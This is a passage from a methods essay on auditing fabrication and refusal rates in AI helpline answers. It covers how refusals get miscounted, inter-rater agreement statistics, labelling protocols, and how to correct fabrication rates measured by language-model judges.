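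An irrelevant reply is not a refusal, although Magesh and colleagues coded accurate but irrelevant replies as refusals. If the tenant asks about the fee and the helpline gives the rule on notice, it has neither declined to answer nor given a reason. The auditors should label the claims as usual and mark the reply unresponsive.

A correction is not always a refusal. If a tenant asks why she has only 14 days to appeal, "The handbook gives 28 days" is a grounded answer to a mistaken question. Models can also deny a premise that is true. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models on questions whose answers appeared only in web pages published after the collection's cut-off date. Without retrieval, 32.4% of the responses denied the question's premise, compared with 13.8% when the models ran a single search. A model that denies a recent event because its documents are older than the event has made a false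 claim, and auditors who count all denials as refusals would mistake that error for caution.

### Miscounted refusals

Many audits find refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". In *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026) re-examined 28,000 responses from their earlier work, all to harmless questions about images. Their keyword rule had flagged 7,532 as refusals. After using a language model to read the flagged responses and a sample of the rest, they estimated that about 138 of the 28,000 were refusals.

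Most of the false alarms came from the safety instructions under test. One prompt told the models to consider whether a request was harmful, illegal or unethical. Many models wrote that it was not and then answered, but the rule counted the words "harmful" and "unethical" as signs of refusal. The rule also missed real refusals, since 27 of 31 standard refusal messages contained no keyword. The estimate of 138 refusals is rough, because when the model judged 580 responses twice, its two sets of refusal labels had a positive agreement of only about 18%. Still, the model would have had to miss nearly all the refusals for the true count to be close to 7,532.

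Small details of a keyword rule can change the result. Kashif and colleagues found that their filter missed 20 refusals, all in response to prompts about North Koreans, because the apostrophe in "can't" was curly instead of straight. Without those 20, one model appeared to refuse prompts about North Koreans 1.15 times as often as prompts about Americans, when the true ratio was 1.76.

Using a language model as the judge instead does not always help. In Khoeurn and colleagues' study, human reviewers decided whether 80 responses to unanswerable questions were refusals. A keyword rule written for the system's own refusal phrases agreed with the reviewers on 67 responses, and the language model judge agreed with them on 45. The rule probably did well because the ordinary system had a set sentence for declining. A helpline's operator could get the same benefit by giving the helpline a standard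 refusal sentence, though auditors would still have to read some of the unflagged replies.

A scoring scale can hide refusals as well. In *Beyond Recall*, Gulaya (2026) asked models to predict how the writers of historical autobiographies had behaved, and language-model judges scored the predictions from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant "refuses or off-base", so an honest refusal scored the same as an answer about the wrong person. A wrong prediction scored 2, so the scale rewarded guessing over refusing. The judges also applied the scale inconsistently, giving 9.4% of 192 refusals an average score of 2 or more. Gulaya suggests that judges were generous to refusals that recited related facts, but a further check found that quoting retrieved text made no measurable difference to the score.

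Some audits remove refusals before scoring. In Kashif and colleagues' two datasets, this removed 154 confirmed refusals, all from one model and most to prompts about North Koreans, which hid the difference in treatment. Similarly, if the helpline declines most questions from weekly tenants but answers most from monthly ones, auditors who score only the answers may find few fabrications and miss that weekly tenants are getting little help.

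## How well human raters agree

A fabrication rate is of little use if a second rater would have labelled different claims as fabricated. Several statistics measure agreement between raters, but when fabrications are rare, some can be high while others are low for the same labels.

### Four measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of claims that both raters labelled the same way. It is easy to understand, but two raters who labelled every claim grounded without reading it would score 100%.

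Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) ÷ (1 − *p*_e)

Here *p*_o is raw agreement and *p*_e is the agreement expected by chance. To calculate *p*_e, the auditor assumes that each rater assigned labels at random, using each label as often as she actually did. If both raters called 95% of claims grounded and the rest fabricated, they would agree by chance on 90.5% of claims (0.95 × 0.95 for "grounded" plus 0.05 × 0.05 for "fabricated"). Kappa is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for anything lower. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two raters.

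Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected when all the labels are pooled and shuffled. It works with any number of raters and can be calculated when some labels are missing. On an ordered scale, it can also count a near miss as a smaller disagreement.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term:

AC1 = (*p*_o − *p*_γ) ÷ (1 − *p*_γ), where *p*_γ = Σ π_k(1 − π_k) ÷ (*K* − 1)

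*K* is the number of labels and π_k is the average share of claims that the raters gave label *k*. With two labels, *p*_γ can't exceed 0.5. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports that Gwet intended this limit because he thought it wrong that kappa's chance term could reach 1. If two raters each call 95% of claims grounded, chance agreement is 90.5% under kappa and 9.5% under AC1.

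### When fabrications are rare

Suppose two raters label 100 of the helpline's claims as grounded or fabricated. They agree that 92 are grounded and 2 are fabricated. Each also labels 3 claims fabricated that the other labels grounded. In a second test, they disagree on 6 claims in the same way, but agree that 47 are grounded and 47 are fabricated.

| | Fabrications rare | Labels balanced |
|---|---|---|
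| Both say grounded | 92 | 47 |
| Both say fabricated | 2 | 47 |
| Only one says fabricated | 3 + 3 | 3 + 3 |
| Raw agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Alpha | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| AC1 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Agreement on "fabricated" | 40% | 94% |

The last row is twice the number of claims that both raters called fabricated, divided by the total number of "fabricated" labels they gave. In the first test that is 4 out of 10.

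With raw agreement of 94%, replacing one rater with the other would change few labels. The kappa of 0.37 is low because the raters often flagged different claims as fabricated. The AC1 of 0.93 is close to raw agreement and adds little to it. When the labels are balanced, the choice of statistic hardly matters.

When raters agree often but kappa is low, researchers often call the result a paradox and prefer AC1. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), two raters each approved 95.0% of the pairs proposed for a Bangla medical question-answering benchmark. They agreed on 90.4% of the pairs, but kappa was −0.011 because the agreement expected by chance was 90.5%. AC1 was 0.894. *BanTMedQA* reports that kappa stops reflecting how much the raters agreed in this case, but it does not claim that chance-corrected agreement was high.

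Kappa seems to have been an accurate measure here, at least for an auditor's purposes. If each rater rejected 5.0% of the pairs and they disagreed on 9.6%, they both rejected only about 0.2%. Two people each rejecting 5% at random would reject the same pair about as often. The raters agreed that most pairs were good, but the figures don't show that they could recognise the same bad ones.

A careless rater can also get a high AC1. A third person who called all 100 of the helpline's claims grounded without reading them would agree with the first rater on 95% of them, with an AC1 of 0.95. Both figures are higher than the careful second rater's, although kappa would be 0.

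Kappa also has a weakness when a label is rare, because it then depends on a handful of claims. If the raters had agreed on one more fabrication in the first test, kappa would have risen from 0.37 to 0.52. In one experiment in *ragR* (2026), which presents software for building and assessing RAG systems, two people disagreed on only 1 of 30 statements, but kappa was 0 because one of them had found every statement supported. Those 30 statements can't show whether the two would recognise the same unsupported claim.

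Alpha can also be low when scores fall in a narrow range. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three people scored 100 answers from a working RAG system. Their average score for faithfulness was 4.78 out of 5, and alpha was 0.01. The paper reasonably attributes the low alpha to the narrow range of scores, not to real disagreement. But the sample is also weak evidence that the raters could tell unfaithful answers from faithful ones.

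It therefore makes sense to publish raw agreement, kappa and AC1 together, as *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) does in a study of social media posts about AI harms. Publishing the underlying counts is even more useful, because readers can calculate all three statistics from them.

In the first test, both raters would report a fabrication rate of 5%, although they agreed on only two of the eight claims that at least one of them had flagged. Raters can therefore agree on a rate without agreeing on which claims are fabricated. In *GroUSE*, Muller, Loison and colleagues (2024) had three people estimate the share of faithful facts in each of a set of test answers. The estimates differed by about 0.05 on average, but the three may have had different facts in mind. An operator who wants only a rate might accept this, but fixing the errors requires knowing which claims are wrong.

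Many papers describe these statistics in words. On Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". Agreement on the labels in the first test is therefore "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. In the comparison of kappa and AC1 on personality disorder diagnoses, one set of ratings was "moderate" by kappa (0.565) and "substantial" by AC1 (0.757). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the scale to AC1.

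Authors describe agreement scores inconsistently. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 as "fair-to-good", while a 2022 survey of text generation calls 0.58 low. The helpline's operator also can't tell from an adjective whether the disagreements would change the audit's result.

### What studies have found

Published agreement between raters on whether a claim is supported ranges from about zero to about 0.9. The kappas of 0.77 for legal answers and 0.81 for financial claims, reported in earlier sections, are near the top of that range.

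Metropolitansky and Larson's study for *VeriTrail* may be the closest to a helpline audit. They took 560 claims from AI answers to 20 questions about the news. Six freelancers took a screening test of 42 claims, and the four who passed and one of the researchers labelled the rest. For each claim, the freelancers had nine or ten articles to check. They chose among five labels: all parts supported, at least one part refuted, conflicting evidence, insufficient evidence, and "I don't understand the claim". They could also mark a claim as uncertain, quote evidence and comment in separate columns.

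Agreement between raters, measured by alpha, was 0.49 overall. It was 0.68 for the 56% of claims that nobody had marked uncertain and 0.38 for those that at least one rater had. Uncertainty marks seem an easy way to find claims that need a second look, but raters still disagreed a good deal on claims they all felt sure about. Metropolitansky and Larson consider their results comparable to those of an earlier study, AmbiFC, where alpha was 0.55 for confident labels and 0.21 for uncertain ones. However, AmbiFC's raters had only short passages to read.

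Agreement was much higher for a university chatbot that explains how students can postpone exams, which Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested in *Unjamming Deferrals*. Three raters scored its answers from 0 to 2 for groundedness, meaning support in the knowledge base, and for correctness. Alpha was 0.894 for groundedness (39 answers) and 0.687 for correctness (43 answers). All three raters gave the same groundedness score to 89.7% of answers and the same correctness score to 55.8%.

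The groundedness figure is encouraging, but the sample is small and some of it was easy. Every rater gave full marks to all the exam-deferral answers scored for groundedness. For correctness, the raters often split between 1 and 2, and one was a little stricter than the others. Fleiss' kappa for correctness was only 0.519 because it counts such a split as complete disagreement, whereas ordinal alpha treats it as partial agreement.

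*DKL* (2026), a study of training models on new documents, found a similar gap. Three people scored a model's answers, some written with retrieved passages and some without. Alpha was about 0.92 with retrieval and 0.66 without. The paper attributes the difference to the longer answers written without retrieval, which averaged 196 words against 135 and often contained stray or invented details. Since the two groups differed in both length and retrieval, either could be the cause.

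Harder material lowers agreement even when fabrications are common. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* chose answers that shared few words with a human-written reference, which raised the proportion of hallucinations to about 35%, so a rare label doesn't explain its kappa of 0.46. In contrast, Valjakka and colleagues reached 0.808 (95% confidence interval 0.729 to 0.879) on whole answers to general-knowledge questions. They had a written protocol, and between 38% and 51% of each model's answers contained a hallucination.

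*The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) reports the lowest agreement. Ten people read AI reasoning about 30 fact-checking items in Korean and flagged any that contained an "unsupported claim". Kappa for most pairs of raters was close to zero. One rater flagged 5% of the items and another flagged all of them. A rater who flags everything has a kappa of 0 with everyone else, which explains part of this result, but among eight of the other raters, eight of the 28 pairs had negative kappas. Three people who did the same task on 200 scientific items in English agreed somewhat better, with kappas of 0.146 to 0.583.

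Shin concludes that human judgement, as researchers usually collect it, is too unstable to serve as a standard for automated measures. As further evidence, he cites the two people who did both tasks. The share of items they flagged differed between the tasks by 28 percentage points for one person and 47.5 for the other, in opposite directions. If one set of items had simply contained more unsupported reasoning, both shares would probably have moved the same way, so the two people seem to have applied the flag inconsistently. This comparison includes only two people, though, and the raters had no specialist training. The study is a good reason not to give untrained people a one-line question, but it doesn't show that trained raters with detailed rules would do as badly.

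Agreement was also low on summaries by older models. The survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) cites work in which three people had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58 on whether a summary was faithful and 0.39 on the type of error.

### Why raters disagree

An auditor can't tell from a kappa of 0.5 why the raters disagreed. Some disagreements are slips, as when a rater calls the helpline's 28-day deadline unsupported because she missed the handbook's page on appeals. Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed their disagreements and found both errors of this kind and reasonable differences in reading the claim or the evidence. Slips can survive extensive checking. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, trained their raters on standard examples, set them a quiz, had a second person review every label and used five language models to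 look for mistakes, but they still thank a colleague for correcting dozens of errors afterwards.

Vague rules cause even careful raters to disagree. Ding and colleagues think the most common gap is that the rules don't say how much outside knowledge a rater may use. For example, one article said that the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963, and an AI summary said that he was the youngest to win the Masters Tournament. A golf fan would call the summary supported because they know the Masters winner receives a green jacket, but the article doesn't mention this.

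Ding and colleagues used a separate label, "Out-Dependent", for sentences that follow from the document only with the help of outside facts. It applied to about 9% of 2,044 summary sentences. Metropolitansky and Larson instead forbade the use of outside knowledge. Under their rules, a claim that Washington is the capital of the United States has insufficient evidence if the articles don't mention it. If a helpline says the tribunal is independent of landlords and the handbook doesn't, either rule would settle the label, which would otherwise depend on the rater.

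Raters sometimes disagree because they have drifted from a rule that already exists. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked two raters whether each AI answer was hedged, qualified or assertive. A plain statement with no qualifying words was supposed to count as "qualified", which most people would not guess. Kappa was 0.498. After the raters reread the definitions and scored the answers again, kappa rose to 1.0 on 359 answers. This is strong evidence that the first disagreement came from how the raters used the definitions, not from the answers. But the raters had already seen these answers, so a fresh sample would have better tested whether they had learned the rule.

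When raters disagree because some lack expertise, the labelling rule can seem vague. Suppose the handbook gives a right of appeal to tenants with a "periodic tenancy", and the helpline tells a monthly tenant that she can appeal. A housing adviser who knows that a monthly tenancy is periodic would call the claim grounded, but a rater who doesn't know this would call it unsupported. A glossary would solve this case, but checking claims against current law requires a rater who knows the law. Even experts can disagree, as they did on nearly half of the harder claims in the SciHal competition.

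Other claims can be read in two ways. One AI summary in Ding and colleagues' data said that a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The article gave 2007 as the year of the protests but not of the move, so the sentence is supported only if "in 2007" refers to the protests. Similarly, if a helpline wrote, "Your landlord must tell you about the rent increase in April," it would be unclear whether the increase or the notice comes in April.

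Ding and colleagues labelled fewer than 1% of sentences ambiguous in this way. The problem may be more common than that, since Metropolitansky and Larson found reasonable differences in interpretation even though their extraction method discards sentences it classifies as ambiguous.

Asking raters for reasons helps to separate these causes. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had raters label 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The raters explained every label, producing 1,933 explanations, and in a second round they judged whether each explanation justified its label. The four raters judged their own explanations as well as the others', according to *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026), which reuses the data. A label was probably a slip if the rater later rejected her own reason for it. When everyone accepts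 the reasons for two different labels, the item probably has two defensible readings.

The second round took 7,732 judgements for 500 items, which is too many for most audits. The helpline's auditors could use the same method on only the disputed claims, of which there were six in the 100-claim test.

### Reporting disagreement or settling it

Some researchers argue that auditors should report disagreement instead of removing it. If a claim has two defensible labels, choosing one hides the fact that the other also fits, and the resulting rate will look more certain than it is. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares making raters choose one option with letting them mark every option they consider reasonable. When the instructions leave room for more than one answer, the forced choice captures less information. Metropolitansky and Larson suggest that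 future studies publish the distribution of raters' labels alongside the single label.

This argument is strong when a claim has two readings but weak for the other causes of disagreement. A rater who misses a page in the handbook has made an error rather than expressed a different opinion. If Sadi and colleagues had published their first set of labels as a range of opinion on how confident the models sounded, that range would mostly have reflected raters misapplying a definition.

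Raters' original labels can be kept even when an operator needs a single label to decide whether to correct a claim or whether the fabrication rate is over a limit. In the 100-claim test, the fabrication rate is 2% if both raters must call a claim fabricated and 8% if one is enough. If the operator's limit is 10%, the disagreements don't affect the result. If the limit is 5%, the result depends on how someone settles the six claims that only one rater called fabricated, and auditors should state this in their report.

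The method of settling disagreements between raters also affects the final labels. Metropolitansky and Larson used the majority label for 81% of claims. For the rest, they used the label given by the researcher who had also taken part, either because there was no majority, because the evidence was in articles the freelancers didn't have, or because the freelancers had missed evidence or misapplied the instructions. Valjakka and colleagues used one rater's labels throughout, which is simple but means that every result reflects that person's habits. They used the second rater's labels only to measure agreement and check quality.

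*BanTMedQA* kept only the pairs that both raters approved. This is a cautious way to build a benchmark, but dropping disputed claims from an audit would be a mistake. In the 100-claim test, dropping them would leave 2 fabrications in 94 claims, or 2.1%, which is close to the lowest rate consistent with the labels.

### A labelling protocol

The helpline's auditors should begin with written rules that name the source, say whether raters may use outside knowledge, and define each label by something a rater can check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, recommends at least two worked examples for each rating, including borderline cases, and a list of things to ignore. To test whether a claim was supported, Metropolitansky and Larson asked raters if they would feel comfortable putting "According to the news articles" in front of it. They also ranked the labels so that a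 claim with one refuted part and one part with conflicting evidence counts as refuted.

A decision tree makes such an order easier to follow. For the helpline, the first question could be whether the sentence declines to answer. If it doesn't, the rater asks whether the handbook supports every part of the claim, including its conditions. If the handbook doesn't, the rater asks whether it contradicts any part. Ding and colleagues' software recorded the answers to such intermediate questions and rejected any final label that contradicted those answers.

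The raters should practise on claims from outside the audit and discuss their disagreements. The auditors can then revise the rules, but they should finalise them before the real labelling starts. If they have to change a rule later, they should relabel every claim it affects and report agreement from before and after the change.

Two people should then label the claims without seeing each other's work or knowing which version of the helpline produced the answer. If the budget doesn't cover labelling everything twice, the auditors should draw a random sample of whole answers in advance for double labelling. If the overlap is left to chance, very few answers may be labelled twice. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026), five social science students reviewed answers from an Icelandic service about the European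 Union. The software prioritised unreviewed answers, so 551 reviews covered 449 answers, and at most 102 answers were reviewed more than once. The reviewers could also see whether an answer came from the service's own articles or from the web, which was unavoidable because they had to judge the sources.

The sample must contain enough fabrications for the auditors to measure agreement on them. In the 100-claim test, eight claims were flagged by at least one rater. At that rate, the auditors would need about 625 double-labelled claims to get 50 flagged ones. They could add answers they suspect are wrong, but they should report agreement on those separately, because the extra fabrications would raise kappa above its value for ordinary answers.

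For every label except an honest refusal, raters should quote the passage they relied on, or record where they searched if they found nothing. They also need a "cannot tell" option for claims that remain unclear after applying the rules. This differs from "unsupported", which means the rater has found that the handbook doesn't back the claim. To stop raters from using "cannot tell" to avoid hard work, the form can require them to list the labels they consider reasonable and give a reason for each.

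The auditors should calculate agreement before anyone discusses the disputed claims. A third person can then use the quoted evidence to settle those claims and record why the raters disagreed on each one, while the original labels stay on file.

High agreement doesn't prove the labels are right. Sadi and colleagues' rules said that a reply which only asks for missing information counts as declining to answer. In the sample that both raters scored for correctness, they both marked all 19 such replies incorrect. This shared mistake helped raise kappa for correctness to 0.853. The researchers found the problem only by checking the labels against the written rules, and they changed 247 labels across the whole study. The helpline's auditors should similarly check a few claims with each label, including claims on which the raters agreed.

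Finally, the report should give agreement for each label. Suppose the raters double-label 420 of the helpline's statements, and one or both choose "cannot tell" for 20 of them. The other 400 might look like this:

| Label | First rater | Second rater | Both | Agreement on the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 340 | 336 | 328 | 97% |
| Contradicted | 20 | 16 | 12 | 67% |
| Unsupported | 24 | 30 | 18 | 67% |
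| Honest refusal | 16 | 18 | 16 | 94% |

Raw agreement is 93.5% and kappa is 0.77, a level often described as substantial. The table shows that the raters recognise grounded claims and honest refusals reliably but have more trouble with "contradicted" and "unsupported". In six cases, one rater chose "contradicted" and the other "unsupported". If the auditors merge those labels into "fabricated", the raters agree on 36 fabrications, and agreement on the label rises to 80%. Another 18 statements were flagged by only one rater, so the share of fabrications among the 400 is between 9% (36) and 13.5% (54), depending on how the third person settles those 18.

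## Labelling by language models and correcting for their errors

Two people can check 400 of the helpline's statements against the handbook, but not the 98,020 claims in the study of Google's AI Overviews. Audits of that size use a language model to label the claims, and people check a sample of its labels. The model's mistakes change the measured fabrication rate, but auditors can correct for this if they know how often the model makes them.

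### How a model rater works

For each claim, a program sends the model a prompt containing the claim, some evidence and a definition of each label, and then reads the label from the reply. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) used a short prompt of this kind in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, where they compared human and model raters on 45 entries to a Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) competition for RAG systems. They sent OpenAI's GPT-4o one sentence from an answer and one passage that the sentence cited. The prompt included a warning that fluent text can contain slight inaccuracies and an instruction to reply with only one of three labels (full, partial or no support).

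Auditors can also ask the model to quote the words it relied on. Software can then check that the quotation appears in the handbook, but a genuine quotation may not support the claim.

The program also needs a rule for replies without a readable label. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, recorded these as wrong answers and marked them for review. In a helpline audit, that default would count formatting faults as fabrications, so it is better to report unreadable replies separately.

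The evidence window is the text the model is given to label a claim. The helpline's auditors might fit the whole handbook into it, but a larger collection has to be searched for relevant passages, and if the search misses the right one, a grounded claim looks unsupported. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biography claims against web search results and then against passages from each person's Wikipedia article. For the systems that wrote long answers, the share of supported claims was about 20 percentage points lower with the Wikipedia passages, and the ranking of the systems changed.

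Large audits rely on model raters mainly because of cost. *PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) compared eight research systems on 2,289 questions with three model judgments per answer, about 55,000 in all. The TREC organisers, who used trained human judges, could afford to cover only 36 questions and the first citation in each sentence.

### Evidence cut off before the model saw it

*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compared two ways of answering 13 questions about 24 research papers. One was an ordinary RAG system. In the other, a model first rewrote the papers as linked wiki pages, then browsed those pages to answer each question. Splitting the answers into 466 claims and having OpenAI's GPT-5.4 check the cited ones took half an hour and cost about $2. GPT-5.4 labelled 40.2% of the wiki's cited claims as supported, compared with 18.9% of the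 RAG system's, and Cochran reported a large advantage for the wiki.

Two people then labelled 100 of the claims, 50 from each system, and their labels exposed an error in the scoring program, which had cut every passage to its first 1,500 characters. The RAG system's passages were about 2,500 characters long and the wiki's were about 430, so the cut affected 128 of the 132 RAG claims and none of the 241 wiki claims. With full passages, the share of supported claims was 53.8% for RAG and 41.5% for the wiki, and Cochran withdrew the original argument.

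A model rater's verdicts also vary from run to run, so Cochran repeated the RAG requests with the passages still cut short. That changed 19 of the 132 verdicts, whereas restoring the full passages changed 57.

The helpline's auditors could not have found the fault from the model's labels alone. "Unsupported" is often the right label for a claim whose evidence is missing, and a second model reading the same shortened passages would probably have given the same labels. The auditors should therefore store the exact text that the model received for each claim and have people label a sample of the claims using the full handbook.

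### How often models and people agree

Even with full passages, GPT-5.4 agreed with one person on 69 of the 100 claims and with the other on 65. Cochran had decided beforehand to require 70% agreement and a kappa of 0.40, and the model did not meet this standard with either person.

Other checks had different results. *ragR* tested GPT-4o mini on 383 statements from answers about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. In the study by Amatya and colleagues, two of the researchers labelled 300 claims that VeriScore had already checked against web search results, without seeing its verdicts. The sample contained similar numbers of accepted and rejected claims.

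The table shows agreement on whether a claim is supported, with kappa in brackets:

| Study | Between the two people | Between the model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Cochran | 94% (0.81) | 69% and 65% (0.40 and 0.33) |
| Amatya and colleagues | 78% (0.50) | 80% and 75% (0.58 and 0.49) |
| *ragR*, three document collections | 95–96% (0.60 to 0.75) | 90–93% (−0.01 to 0.30) |

VeriScore's labels matched each annotator's about as often as the annotators' labels matched each other, so replacing one annotator with VeriScore would have changed little.

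In *ragR*, the model had the highest raw agreement in the table and the lowest kappas. Unsupported statements were rare, which can lower kappa, but the two people who labelled the same statements still reached a kappa of at least 0.60. The model seldom flagged the statements that the two people flagged. *ragR* calls the agreement very strong, which is fair for the overall share of supported statements but not for finding the unsupported ones.

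The direction of the model's errors also varied by document. The average share of supported statements based on the model's labels was too low for answers about the anatomy textbook (83%, compared with 92% based on human labels) and too high for answers about the policy brief (98%, compared with 95%).

In every remaining disagreement in Cochran's sample, the people called the claim supported, while GPT-5.4 called it partly supported or, in a few cases, contradicted. Both had the same instruction to be strict about anything that went beyond the passage, but the model applied it more strictly. If an audit counted partly supported claims as ungrounded, a rater like this would make the rate of ungrounded claims too high.

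GPT-4o was more lenient than people in the TREC study. When people labelled 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages from scratch, their labels matched GPT-4o's for 56% of the pairs. People found no support in 35% of the pairs, while GPT-4o found none in 18%, so using GPT-4o's labels instead of people's would have roughly halved the measured rate of wholly unsupported citations.

The human raters were not necessarily right when they disagreed with GPT-4o. Thakur and colleagues had another person relabel a sample of the disputed pairs. For pairs from the from-scratch condition, the new label matched GPT-4o's 51% of the time and the original human's 31% of the time. Some of the original raters had missed a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage, or had apparently relied on memory. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as treating police and security specialists as the same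 and overlooking the end of a sentence. Because the sample contained only disputed pairs, these percentages don't measure how reliable either rater was overall.

In a second condition, people saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The two conditions covered different questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but people may well have deferred to the model, which is why human checkers should not see the label they are checking.

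A second model is a weaker check than a person. On the pairs where GPT-4o and people disagreed, Llama 3.1 agreed with GPT-4o far more often than with the people. GPT-4o may have been right, or the two models may tend to make the same errors.

Agreement between models depends on the task too. Cochran also had GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro score whole answers from 1 to 10 for groundedness, and their rankings of the answers were almost uncorrelated (0.04). The correlation was 0.81 when they scored how well an answer connected findings from two or more papers, which the instructions defined more concretely. A vague request to score groundedness therefore seems a poor substitute for labelling claims.

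### Hedges, refusals and a model's own answers

Model raters can mistake fabrications for cautious replies. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, 784 factual questions without giving it any documents, and had the same model label its answers as correct, wrong or refusals. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then relabelled them using web search. Of the 147 answers Qwen had labelled as refusals, Gemini changed 38 to wrong. Kazei attributes this to Gemini classing as fabrications some answers that Qwen had treated as hedging.

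When asked who was US attorney general in February 2025, Qwen answered, "As of February 2025, there is no United States Attorney General", and then labelled its own answer a refusal. The answer makes a false claim, although its opening resembles an admission of limited knowledge. The rater's instructions should limit refusals to replies that decline to answer, regardless of their opening words.

Qwen labelled its own answers, so its labels may have been biased in their favour. In 84 of its 102 disagreements with Gemini, Qwen gave the more favourable label. But a small model might miss errors in any model's answers, and no person checked which labels were right.

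Other results don't show a consistent bias of this kind. In *ragR*, GPT-4o mini both wrote and judged the answers, yet it rated them less relevant on average than people did for all three documents. People gave full marks to every answer about two of the documents, so the model could not have rated those answers higher than they did. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Google's Gemma 4 was much worse at telling right from wrong biology answers when they came from Gemma 3, an earlier model in its own family, than when they came from Qwen 2.5. Mistral Large, from another developer, had the same difficulty, so the cause was probably something in Gemma 3's answers.

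A proper test would need human labels for answers from the rater's own model family and from other families. Until then, using a rater from a different developer, as Cochran did, is an easy precaution.

### Correcting the rate

Two error rates are enough to correct a fabrication rate. Sensitivity is the share of fabricated claims that the model flags, and specificity is the share of all other claims that it clears. The flagged claims are a mixture of fabrications it caught and sound claims it flagged by mistake:

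observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model raters. Their version estimates the share of correct answers instead of fabrications, so sensitivity and specificity swap places.

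Suppose the helpline's rater has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and flags 10% of claims. The corrected fabrication rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or about 6.7%. Of every 1,000 claims, about 67 are fabricated and the rater catches 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the other 933, so nearly half its flags are false alarms.

If the rater flags 5% of claims, the corrected rate is zero, because it would flag that many even if none were fabricated. If it flags only 3%, the corrected rate is negative, which means chance has affected the counts or the specificity estimate is wrong for these claims.

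With these error rates, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above. This makes the difference between good and bad systems look smaller than it is.

The correction fails if the rater can't tell fabricated claims from others. Sensitivity and specificity then sum to about 1, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. A kappa near zero, like the one for the policy brief in *ragR*, indicates the same problem.

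### The uncertainty of a corrected rate

Auditors have to estimate the language model's two error rates from claims that people have also labelled. Lee and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth, so if people miss fabrications, the corrected rate won't include them either.

The standard error of the corrected rate has three parts:

√[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *f*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*_F + (1 − *f*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*_N ] ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1)

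Here *p* is the observed rate among *n* claims, *f* is the corrected rate, *s* is sensitivity and *c* is specificity. People have labelled *m*_F claims as fabricated and *m*_N as not fabricated. The first term shrinks as the model labels more claims, but the other two shrink only as people label more. For the 95% interval, Lee and colleagues first adjust the counts slightly to make the interval more reliable for small samples, then multiply the standard error by 1.96.

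Say that the model labels 20,000 of the helpline's claims and flags 10%. An interval based only on those labels runs from 9.6% to 10.4%, which looks precise but excludes the corrected rate of 6.7%. The interval for the corrected rate depends on how many claims people have checked:

| Claims labelled by people | Fabricated: flagged by the model | Not fabricated: cleared by the model | 95% interval for the true rate |
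|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 133 of 140 | 1.2% to 12.4% |
| 750 | 40 of 50 | 665 of 700 | 4.4% to 9.1% |

If the operator's limit is 10%, only the larger sample shows that the helpline is below it. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from specificity, because most claims are not fabricated and a small error in the specificity estimate affects all of them. These intervals also treat claims as independent, and resampling whole answers would usually give wider intervals.

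Lee and colleagues suggest using a small pilot sample to decide how many human labels of each kind to collect. Finding enough fabrications is again harder. Auditors could plant errors in sound answers, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, which would make sensitivity look too high.

Auditors can also draw separate random samples of flagged and cleared claims. Amatya and colleagues balanced their sample by VeriScore's verdict, so their results show how often each verdict was right, rather than sensitivity and specificity. On claims where both people agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. An auditor can't put these figures into the formula above, but can weight them by how often the rater uses each label. If the helpline's rater flagged 10% of claims and had the same success rates, the true rate would be 0.10 × 0.65 + 0.90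 × 0.03, or 9.2%. The rater would wrongly flag 3.5% of all claims and wrongly clear 2.7%, so the errors would nearly cancel out. These success rates change with the fabrication rate, so auditors need to estimate them again for each audit.

### When error rates differ between systems

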